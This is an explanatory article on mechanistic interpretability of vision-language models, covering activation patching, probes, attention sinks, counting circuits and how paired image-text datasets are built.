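# Mechanistic interpretability of vision-language models and the controls that separate visual from textual effects

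## How a vision-language model answers, and why the source of an answer is hard to tell

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers look for the components that carry out a task, change them, and observe what happens to the output. They developed most of these methods on text-only models. VLMs add a difficulty because they contain a complete language model, which can often answer a question about a picture without the picture.

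In an example from Visual CounterFact, a dataset of everyday objects in false colours, a VLM receives a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue and the question "What color is this strawberry?" The image supports "blue", the visual answer, while stored knowledge about strawberries supports "red", the prior answer. With an ordinary photograph, both answers are "red", so the output doesn't show whether the model relied on the image or on stored knowledge.

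### From pixels to the first word

Many of the open models that interpretability researchers study are adapter models, which join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a small trained connector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, one of the simplest models of this kind.

The strawberry photograph first goes through the image encoder, CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. CLIP divides the photograph into square patches and outputs a vector for each. In the later version LLaVA-1.5, a picture of 336 × 336 pixels becomes a 24 × 24 grid, giving 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A projection then converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings. In the original LLaVA, the projection is a single matrix multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and W is a matrix learned in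 training. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, have the same length as word embeddings and occupy positions in the same sequence, but no word corresponds to them.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projection, using images with captions. They then fine-tune on a large set of multimodal instructions and responses, updating part of the language model too. The language model therefore still has nearly everything it learned from text when it receives the image of the strawberry.

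The language decoder receives the 576 image tokens followed by the question tokens, and processes them through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5). Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer ℓ as

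x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention sublayer and m the output of the MLP sublayer. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position it may draw on, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and in a decoder of this type a position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones.

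In LLaVA, the image tokens come before the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The strawberry's blue color can affect the answer only if attention carries information about it to the last token, either directly or through the question tokens. The output layer then turns the last token's final residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. Whichever of "blue" and "red" has the higher logit is the more likely answer.

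Cross-attention models keep image features out of the text sequence and add extra attention sublayers to the text layers so they can use those features. A natively multimodal model is a single network trained on images and text together from early on, whereas an adapter model connects two networks trained separately.

### Three sources, one answer

An answer can come from the image, from the wording of the question and any answer options, or from the model's prior. The question "Is this blue strawberry blue or red?" reveals the colour, and so does a multiple-choice list in which only one entry is a colour. The prior is what the model has learned in training to treat as likely before it receives an image, such as strawberries being red.

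Accuracy shows how many answers are right but not where they came from. To measure how much this matters, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five commercial and open models the questions from 18 widely used benchmarks without the images, and sampled eight responses per question from each model. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge across academic subjects. Yuan and colleagues then discarded all yes/no items that the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time without the image, and all items of other types answered correctly more than 50% of the time. This removed 9,465 of 23,250 items, or 40.7%. They trace the problem to the same two non-visual sources, leakage from the text and world knowledge.

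*MIRAGE* (2026) found that every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark tested when the images were removed. Some of that accuracy is luck, since blind guessing among four options scores 25%. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it, so the text alone helps very little on a carefully built set.

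A high text-only score shows that a model can answer from the text, but the model may still use the image to answer the same questions when the image is present. Text-only accuracy close to zero on a question set shows that the image matters somewhere in the computation, but not where.

### What attention maps leave out

An obvious next step is to inspect the attention weights from a text token to the image tokens, which researchers draw over the picture as a heat map. If the weights for the word "strawberry" fall on the fruit, the model may have taken the colour from there, but the map alone does not show that it did.

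*See What You Are Told* (2025) found that such maps gave heavy weight to the same irrelevant image tokens whatever the word. The word "banana", for instance, put heavy weight on tokens that had nothing to do with the banana. The paper named these tokens visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where tokens with little meaning receive much of the attention.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin et al., 2026) looked for sinks in ten VLMs. It counted an image token as a sink if the token received at least 100 times its even share of attention and lay outside the box around the object in question. In seven of the ten models, sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. The language model seems largely responsible. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and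 sinks take 2% of the attention within the image in the first and 24% in the second.

The team then removed the sinks. A head sets its weights by matching a query vector from one token against a key vector from another, and the sinks had keys pointing in the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. Removing that component changed the attention maps drastically. In the four sink-bearing models with ordinary full attention, the most-attended image token almost never fell on the queried object before the edit, but did so in 16% to 72% of cases afterwards. Accuracy changed by at most three points. The maps could change this much with little effect on the answers because attention weight doesn't measure how much information a token passes on, and these sinks pass on very little. Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a limited window, and its sinks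 in those layers contribute real content to the output.

Apart from the problem of sinks, the sharpness of an attention map doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) counted the separate hot spots in the attention maps of three VLMs and compared the counts with whether the answers were right. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation was 0.001 (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036). Yet when they masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, so attention does carry visual information that the model needs.

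*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding that most complicates the strawberry example. It identifies heads in PaliGemma that help determine whether the model gives the visual answer or the prior answer. In both cases, those heads put between half and nine tenths of their attention on the image tokens. The cases differed in the content the heads drew from the attended positions, which a heat map does not show.

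### The tools and what each can show

Researchers therefore work directly with activations, the vectors that a model computes while it processes an input. Their tools support three kinds of claim: that some information is present at a place in the network, that an activation is sufficient to change the answer, or that an activation is necessary for the answer. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

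The logit lens tests whether information about a word is present partway through the network. It applies the model's own output layer to a residual-stream vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives every word a score, so one can track "blue" and "red" from layer to layer. Applying the lens to LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues found a long silent phase up to layer 16, and the correct answer began to pull ahead of its best rival only around layer 21. The lens also works on image tokens. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), earlier work on LLaVA found that image tokens come to resemble related words in deeper layers and that the model extracts object information at the last token. Failing to find a word is weaker evidence than finding it, because a middle layer may hold the colour in a form that the output layer cannot translate.

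A probe also shows only that information is present in a model's activations. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those activations to predict a property, such as whether the fruit is blue. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, warns that a highly accurate probe does not establish that the model goes on to use the information. In two of the three model families that Mann and colleagues probed, a probe on a single layer's activations separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on a test of object recognition (an AUROC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models still gave the wrong answers, even though their activations contained signs of the errors.

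Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. A researcher runs the model on one input and saves the activations, then runs it on a second input and records the output. The third run repeats the second with one activation replaced by its saved value from the first. If the first input shows a red strawberry and the second shows the blue one, a patch that changes the answer from "blue" to "red" shows that the activation was sufficient to change the answer.

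Patching can also test necessity, depending on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour, from noising, which copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one to see what breaks it. The two can give different results, so researchers who run only one can miss part of a mechanism. Suppose two heads both carry "blue" to the last token and either is enough. Noising one head at a time misses both, because the other still delivers the colour, but denoising finds both, because restoring either one brings "blue" back. Now suppose instead that one head must locate the fruit before a second can fetch its colour, and that the corrupted picture shows a red fruit in a different place. Noising finds both heads, because breaking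 either one ruins the answer. Denoising finds only the second, because its saved output already carries "blue", while restoring the first only directs the second to the right spot in the wrong picture.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If ablating a head makes the answer "blue" disappear, the head was necessary under those conditions. If the answer survives, the head may still have contributed to it, because other heads sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads made up about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation is also crude because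 it removes everything the head was doing, which may include work unrelated to colour.

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on one token attending directly to another. Geva and colleagues set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity across a window of neighbouring layers, which makes the attention weights zero. In two text-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they stopped the last token from attending to the subject of a factual sentence, and the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked middle-to-upper layers. The equivalent test in a VLM would stop the last token from attending to the strawberry's image tokens. If this had no effect, it would show only that the direct route is unnecessary at those layers, because the colour might already have reached the question tokens in earlier layers.

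Steering adds a vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations to shift its output in a chosen way. For the strawberry, a researcher might subtract the average activation for blue objects from the average for red ones and add the difference during the blue-strawberry run. If the answer becomes "red", adding the vector is sufficient to change it. This does not show that the model normally relies on that direction, because a large enough vector can change an answer through a route that no ordinary input uses.

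### The restoration score

A patch rarely has an all-or-nothing effect, so researchers measure how far it moves the output from one run towards the other. The usual quantity is the logit difference, the score for one candidate answer minus the score for a rival. Lietzow and colleagues define the restoration score as

restoration = (patched − target) / (source − target)

with all three terms in logit differences. Take "red" minus "blue" and some invented numbers. The target run, on the blue strawberry, gives −1, so "blue" is ahead. The source run, on the red strawberry, gives +3. After the patch the blue-strawberry run gives +1. The score is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, meaning that the patch closed half of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patched run matches the source.

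In this example the answer has already flipped to "red", although half of the gap remains. Counting changed answers would score this patch as a complete success, and would score a patch that moved the difference from −1 to −0.1 as having no effect. Probabilities distort the size of an effect in a different way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

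Logit differences can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge, because a patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its preferences. If the patch erased the preference for "blue" without transferring any information about red, the difference would rise from −1 to 0 and the score would be 0.25. Checking the two logits separately shows whether "red" went up or "blue" came down.

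### Whatever differed between the two runs

The most important rule for interpreting the evidence on VLMs is that **a patching result reflects only what differed between the two runs**. In the red-and-blue pair, both runs contain a strawberry and the same question. The parts of the model that recognise the fruit or restrict the answer to colour words therefore have similar activations in both runs, so swapping them has little effect. These parts may score close to zero even if the model can't answer correctly without them.

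The choice of pair therefore determines what a study can find. Changing the strawberry from red to blue while keeping the question fixed picks out parts that carry visual colour. Keeping the blue strawberry and changing the question to "What color is a strawberry usually?" picks out parts that respond to which kind of answer the user wants. Lietzow and colleagues used the second contrast in their main experiments and note that it does not directly isolate the parts that process colour in the image. When they varied the image instead, ablating the heads they identified changed 1.8–40.6% of visual answers, depending on the model, compared with 0.8–7.5% in the main analysis. Visual answers were harder to disrupt than answers from prior knowledge under both contrasts, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the pair.

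Random noise is an especially poor contrast because it changes so much at once. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping one landmark for another in factual prompts for the text model GPT-2 XL. Noise produced peaks in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. It also produced a sharp peak around layer 16 that hardly appeared when they swapped landmarks. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that no real input produces, though they call their evidence tentative.

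Causal work on VLMs began with *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Palit, Pandey and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching from research on factual recall, to BLIP, a cross-attention model. They corrupted all 577 vectors of the image encoding with noise, then restored one state at a time, a single token at a single layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They used colour questions because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, against 3% of counting questions. The counting score was so low partly because BLIP wrote digits where the dataset had words.

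Averaged over 200 examples, restoring a state had a sizeable effect only in the final layer of the question encoder and in the last three of the answer decoder's twelve layers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model may process vision and language separately until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still matter a little. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because BLIP's question encoder attends to the image in layer after layer, so a state restored early on is soon mixed with information from the corrupted image. Restoring one state at a time cannot show which explanation is right, and Palit and colleagues suggest restoring the clean image at several points at once.

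## Which behaviours can be studied this way

Activation patching and related methods work on only some VLM behaviours. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) set out most of the conditions a behaviour must meet. They were looking for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for most of a model's performance on one task.

### What a task must offer

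The model has to perform well above chance. If it is guessing, there is no mechanism behind the right answers for patching to find. The restoration score would also be mostly noise, because its denominator is the gap between two runs' logit differences, which is close to zero if the model hardly distinguishes a red strawberry from a blue one.

The answer should be a single token, or at least differ from the alternative answer at the first token, because researchers take the logit difference at the last token of the prompt, where the model has scored only the next token. "Golden retriever" and "golden eagle" begin with the same word, so these scores can't distinguish them. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts with one-word answers. In *Counting Circuits*, the prompt ended with "Answer with the number only" so that the count would come first.

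Studying a behaviour this way also requires a second input with a different correct answer, since a patch can only carry over what differs between two runs. The positions in the two inputs have to line up, because a patch copies a vector from one position to the same position in the other run. In the text prompts about people and landmarks, Nikankin and colleagues always kept the name in the first four tokens and discarded prompts that didn't fit. Pictures similarly need a fixed size and layout. If the strawberry moves to another corner, a patch on its old image tokens copies background.

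Finally, researchers need the model's weights, because they have to read and overwrite activations in the middle of a run. Many also need gradients. Patching each component separately takes one run per component, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ (a_source − a_target) · ∂M/∂a

where a_source and a_target are a component's activations in the two runs and ∂M/∂a is the gradient of the output measure M in the target run. This is a straight-line approximation and can be badly wrong where the network's response curves. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the gradient over five steps between the two inputs to reduce the error.

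### Behaviours that meet the conditions

The table gives a contrast and an output measure for ten behaviours. The measure is a logit difference in every row but the last. Nikankin and colleagues built image and text versions of the first five tasks.

| Behaviour | Contrast | Output measure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Same scene, different number of objects | One number minus the other |
| Arithmetic | Picture of "56 + 14" and picture of another sum | One result minus the other |
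| Spatial order | Same coloured objects in a different order | One object's colour minus the other's |
| Facts about a pictured person or landmark | Photograph of a different person or landmark | One fact, such as a country, minus the other |
| Sentiment | A happy scene and a sad scene | "Happy" minus "sad" |
| Colour and size | Object in its usual colour and in a false one, or two objects with their usual sizes reversed | Visual answer minus prior answer |
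| Reading text in images | Same picture with a different printed word | One word minus the other |
| Object hallucination | Same picture with and without the object in question | "Yes" minus "no" |
| Image against statement | Same picture with a true statement in the prompt, then a false one | Answer the image supports minus answer the statement supports |
| Robot action | Same camera images with a different instruction | Error in the predicted movement, or distance moved |

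Some of these contrasts are much cleaner than others. Two counting images can differ by only a couple of dots, but it's hard to turn a happy scene into a sad one without changing faces, postures and perhaps the whole setting. A sentiment circuit may therefore include parts that respond to those other changes.

### Counting dots

Counting is convenient to study because a short program can draw any number of objects and record the right answer. *Counting Circuits* uses three sets of images with one to ten objects each. SynDot images show black dots on a white canvas, with at most one dot in each square of a grid so that dots never overlap. SynPoly images show small polygons of three to six sides in random colours. For SynReal, an image generator produced realistic cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish and people, and human checkers verified the labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in 76% of the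 SynDot images and 54% of the SynPoly images, compared with 24% and 33% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The team then made 100 pairs of dot images, such as three dots and five dots in an otherwise unchanged layout. They patched Qwen2.5-VL-7B's residual stream from one image's run into the other's, one group of tokens and one layer at a time, and recorded how often the answer flipped to the first image's count. Before layer 15 (of 28), copying the image tokens had a strong and steady effect. From layer 15 on, this effect fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last token rose to a peak at layer 23. Copying the instruction tokens did almost nothing. The team concludes that the count passes directly from the image tokens to the last token, mainly in layers 15 to 22. The evidence against a route through the instruction tokens is weaker than it looks, because the measure counts only complete flips and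 misses smaller effects.

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same handover. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the image tokens also lost their effect, but the last token did not take over. The team suggests that LLaVA's counting circuitry is underdeveloped. LLaVA also fails the accuracy condition because it miscounts three quarters of the dot images, so in most pairs there may be no correct count to transfer.

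Next they patched single attention heads and found that 43 of the model's 784 heads were important, meaning that patching the head changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. To see what a head contributes, they built HeadLens, a version of the logit lens for one head at a time. It sends the head's output through the model's own projection, then a learned correction shared by all heads in the layer, then the output layer, which yields a list of words. A probe would have been of little use here because, as the team points out, a linear probe can read the count from images this simple with over 99% accuracy before the language model has done any processing.

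The important heads fall into two main groups. Routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and pass on information about number. Aggregation heads come later and collect counts written by earlier layers. The most important head, in layer 26, puts 3% of its attention on the image, yet its top HeadLens word is the correct count in 55% of cases. The team also describes visual grounding heads in layer 1, whose outputs translate into words for colours and shapes. None of the twenty most important heads is in layer 1, but this is little evidence against the grounding heads. Both images in a pair contain black dots, so heads that detect black or round things have little to transfer.

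The team used these findings to fine-tune the model on 8,000 dot and polygon images, adding a training term that pulled attention towards the objects and sharpening the attention of the counting heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on SynReal and from 58.8% to 64.2% on PixMo-Count, a set of real photographs. The average over three general benchmarks rose by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same images without the two additions produced slightly more than half of the counting gains and about two thirds of the general gain, so much of the improvement did not depend on knowing the circuit.

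For comparison, they trained the model to name the colour or shape of a single figure. It learned this almost perfectly, but its general scores fell by 0.3 points on average. The team infers that counting shares components with visual reasoning more broadly, whereas colour recognition does not. Ablation results also suggest this, since the twenty most important heads for counting overlapped considerably with those for reasoning-heavy tasks, while the heads for colour overlapped very little with those for any other task. The training comparison isn't exact, because the colour-and-shape training used 4,960 images and adjusted a different set of weights.

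### Robot instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to control a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Many VLAs output continuous numbers, so researchers can't compare the scores of two words. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) instead used the error that two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are trained to reduce.

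Both models generate a movement by starting from random noise and gradually turning it into an action. Training mixes noise x₀ with a recorded movement x₁:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The model receives this mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. The output measure is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one.

Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed only the instruction, not the camera images, so any difference between the runs came from the text. They replaced a noun or verb with a synonym or a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed a direction ("right" for "left"), named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

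Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models' action experts, the parts that generate movement. Naming an absent object had a much smaller effect. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, as one would expect if the model relied on the scene to identify the object.

These estimates came from attribution patching, and Wulff and Cangelosi checked some of the layers with activation patching. The two methods' results correlated strongly for GR00T (r = 0.946) but not significantly for π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49). In four of π0.5's layers, the effect of a reversed direction was near zero under attribution patching but strongly negative under activation patching. The attribution results for π0.5 are therefore weak evidence on their own, and anyone using attribution patching on a new model needs to check it against activation patching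 on that model.

The choice of measure also limits the conclusions. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every run against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "the left plate" to "the right plate" and the robot correctly heads for the right plate, its error rises, just as it would if the new wording had only disrupted the model. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction influences the movement, but not that the model interprets it correctly. To test that, Wulff and Cangelosi propose letting the robot act on the changed instruction and watching the outcome.

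Other researchers measure the movement itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) activated groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and recorded how far a simulated robot's gripper travelled. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" groups.

### Colours and shapes in CLIP's encoder

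Image encoders output vectors, so they have no word scores either. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined CLIP's encoder for the source of binding errors, in which a model detects the right attributes but attaches them to the wrong objects. They gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle, with the caption "a green square". A gradient-based heat map highlighted both shapes, although neither matched the caption.

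They suspected superposition, meaning that one neuron represents several features. To look for it, they drew 500 images with one to five simple shapes each and recorded 24,576 neurons across the encoder's 24 blocks. For each neuron, they took the thirty images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features appeared: five shapes, six colours and five positions. If aᵢ is feature i's share of the total, the neuron's entropy is

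H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Low entropy means that a few features dominate. One low-entropy neuron in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then measured, for every pair of features, how much the 1,000 lowest-entropy neurons responded to both and how well CLIP's final image vectors separated them. Pairs with more overlap in the neurons tended to be closer together in the final vectors and easier to confuse. The researchers call this correlation weak, although their abstract claims that superposition "directly hinders" the representation of combined features.

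The study did not intervene on any neuron, so the cause remains open. Circles and squares might share neurons and have similar final vectors because CLIP treats them as similar. The study also measured confusion in CLIP's single summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch, where attributes that merge in the summary may still be separate. A more direct test would be to ablate the shared neurons and check whether binding errors change.

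More recent work does use causal methods on encoders. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies causal tracing to the vision encoders of VLMs and tests whether the image tokens that most influence an answer cover the region the question is about.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A researcher can also keep the inputs fixed and compare a model before and after training. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four environments using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful actions. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid with holes; in EzPoints, it combines two number cards to make 12; in Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets; and in a simulated home, it searches for objects.

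Success in FrozenLake rose from 16% to 78%, with large gains elsewhere. Better decisions alone could explain this, so Zhang and colleagues also asked questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points, whereas training the model to imitate expert demonstrations did not improve it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to read the answers to these questions from the model's activations at 11 stages of training. In FrozenLake, accuracy at the encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69%, while accuracy at layer 17 of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. They conclude that RL improved how the language model uses visual information rather than how well the encoder perceives.

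The encoder probe is weak support for the second half of that conclusion. The language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so if a probe can read the number of holes from layer 17 with 81% accuracy before training, the encoder's output must already contain more information than the encoder probe could extract. A probe that misses this much could also miss a change in the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stable accuracy does not rule out such a change.

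They also tracked the average attention to an image token relative to the average over all tokens. It rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 during training. To test whether more attention to the image could help, they added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers.

| Intervention on the untrained model | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
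|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| More attention to image tokens | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| More attention to text tokens | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

The results consistently favour the image, but some of the gains are tiny. They amount to nine more correct answers out of 180 on FrozenLake, two out of 180 on EzPoints and four out of 140 on Sokoban. The intervention may also be much stronger than the change it is meant to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues learned the constant during training, relative attention to image tokens in Sokoban rose from 0.41 to 0.63, about twelve times the shift they had reported for RL. Extra attention to the image can help somewhat, but it's unclear how much of RL's improvement came from the small shift in attention it produced.

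### Behaviours that fit badly

A model may write several hundred words of reasoning before it answers, so measuring a patch's effect on the first token shows only how the patch changes the start of the text. Visual and textual effects also become hard to separate, because once the model has written "the strawberry is blue", it can take the colour from its own text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that existing attribution methods struggle with contributions that pass through intermediate reasoning, and that they give too little weight to relevant parts of the image. Its method, VTRACE, counts indirect paths between tokens as well as direct ones. This helps to identify which words and image regions contributed to the answer, but not which heads or layers were involved.

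Researchers can also intervene on whole steps of reasoning. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) did so with a system that produces intermediate text and images. Removing or contradicting the text left the reasoning partly functional, while removing the intermediate image or corrupting it with noise impaired it considerably more.

Open description is hard to study with paired inputs because a picture has many acceptable captions, and two captions can't be matched word by word once their wording diverges. Circuit tracing doesn't need a pair because it explains one chosen word on one prompt. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, which approximates the layer's output using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated how much each feature contributed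 to later features and to the output. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used circuit tracing on captions and linked nouns and adjectives to small regions of the image.

Circuit tracing takes a lot of computation and manual work, and its results are hard to evaluate. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to compute the graph for a simple question, and about 20 GPU-hours to identify what about 1,000 features in a graph responded to. Experts then grouped the features by hand. The team ran the interventions on the substitute network and judged the results by inspection. So far, this work has mostly produced interesting case studies rather than measured success rates.

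Patching is poorly suited to tasks that a model fails, but researchers can at least use circuit tracing to examine a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues looked at why Gemma miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for "hand" strongly activated features for "five", which outweighed the visual evidence for six. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they compared many hands, including some whose fingers the model counts correctly.

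Outsiders can't study closed models this way. They can change the image or the prompt and record the answers, but they can't access the activations to patch them. The VLMs in the experiments above are all open and fairly small, mostly between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and the October 2026 studies did not go beyond that range. Larger models would often make better subjects because they fail fewer tasks, but nobody has yet shown that the handover in the dot-counting experiments also happens in them.

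## How the image-and-text datasets are built

Patching requires pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and have known answers. Ordinary photo collections contain almost no such pairs, such as two photos that are identical except that a strawberry is red in one and blue in the other. Researchers therefore generate images, scrape them from the web, or annotate existing ones, and most datasets combine these methods. A generated image may not show what the researcher asked for, a scraped image may reveal the answer, and a label may be wrong in the same way as the model it is used to test.

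Nikankin and colleagues built the datasets for their five paired tasks in several ways. In each task, a model answers the same kind of question about an image and about a text. The table gives the number of prompts for one of their models, Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Text prompts | Image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Generated picture of objects | 1,524 | 383 |
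| Arithmetic | Calculation in characters | Same kind of calculation, printed in black on white | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spatial order | Colours of four objects, left to right | Rendered scene with four objects | 1,865 | 1,925 |
| Facts | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph from Wikimedia Commons | 416 | 1,265 |
| Sentiment | First 20 tokens of a scene description | Picture generated from a description | 232 | 245 |

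### Generating images

If a program draws the image, the label is correct by construction. For the arithmetic task, Nikankin and colleagues printed each calculation in large black type at the centre of a small white image. These images need little checking, and they contain no information that the text lacks.

For spatial order, they used scenes from CLEVR, an existing collection of computer-rendered pictures of simple solid shapes. They chose scenes with four objects because three were too easy for models, which did much worse with five. They then wrote the text version from the scene, listing the colours from left to right and asking, for instance, for the colour of the third object. With the image, the model has to find the objects and work out their order, while the text already lists them in order. If a model does better on the text, part of the reason may be that the text version is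 an easier task.

The counting task needed pictures of everyday objects, so the researchers generated them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture matching a description. Each text prompt lists seven objects of up to four types, drawn from a set of 30 types such as bananas, forks and books. The researchers prompted the model for the same numbers of objects, but it often produced the wrong number, so they checked every image by hand and discarded those with the wrong count. This left only 383 images for 1,524 texts.

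Checking the images by hand and discarding those with the wrong count makes the labels correct, but it also changes the sample. A generator probably gets the count right more often when the objects are few and well separated, and such images would also be easier for a VLM. The remaining images may therefore be easier than a random set of seven-object scenes, which would make the gap between text and image accuracy look smaller than it is.

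For the sentiment task, ChatGPT wrote 120 scene descriptions for each of "happy", "sad" and "neutral". The researchers removed those that didn't convey the right mood, and a second image generator, Flux, made pictures from the rest. After another check by hand, 245 pictures remained. The labels rest on the researchers' judgement because no program can confirm that a picture is sad. The text can also make the mood more explicit than the picture does. One description has a child running through daisies with "laughter echoing in the sunshine", and the word "laughter" is almost enough to determine the answer.

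### Editing photographs

Researchers can have an image model change one thing in a real photograph instead of generating a whole scene. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. They wanted to train small VLMs to change their answers when the relevant part of an image changes, so they needed pairs of images for which the same question has different answers.

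They started with 5,079 multiple-choice questions about images. For each one, a VLM (Qwen3.8-27B) received the image, the question, the options and the correct answer. It picked one of the wrong options and wrote an instruction for an edit that would make it right. An edit had to meet four rules:

- It changes one object or one attribute and leaves everything else alone.
- Afterwards the chosen option is clearly true and the old answer clearly false.
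- It does not depend on details too small to see, a new camera angle or a major rearrangement of the scene.
- The instruction says what is there now and where, what should replace it, and what must stay the same, including the background, framing and lighting.

Qwen-Image-3.0, an image editor, then carried out the instructions. It ran without failing on 4,396 of the 5,079 images (86.6%), at a total cost of about 643 yuan. A VLM then checked whether the edits were usable, and 2,959 pairs (58.3% of the original set) passed. Sun and colleagues released these pairs as CWBench.

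They describe this last check as confirming that the answer has changed and the rest of the scene has not, but their published prompt tests something slightly different. The checking model receives the two images and the edit instruction, but not the question or the answer options, and scores from 0 to 1 how faithfully the edit follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the scene. If a photograph contains two red strawberries and the instruction mentions only one, the editor could turn that one blue and earn a high score, even though "What color is the strawberry?" would then have two defensible answers. Asking the question of people who see only the edited image would catch this.

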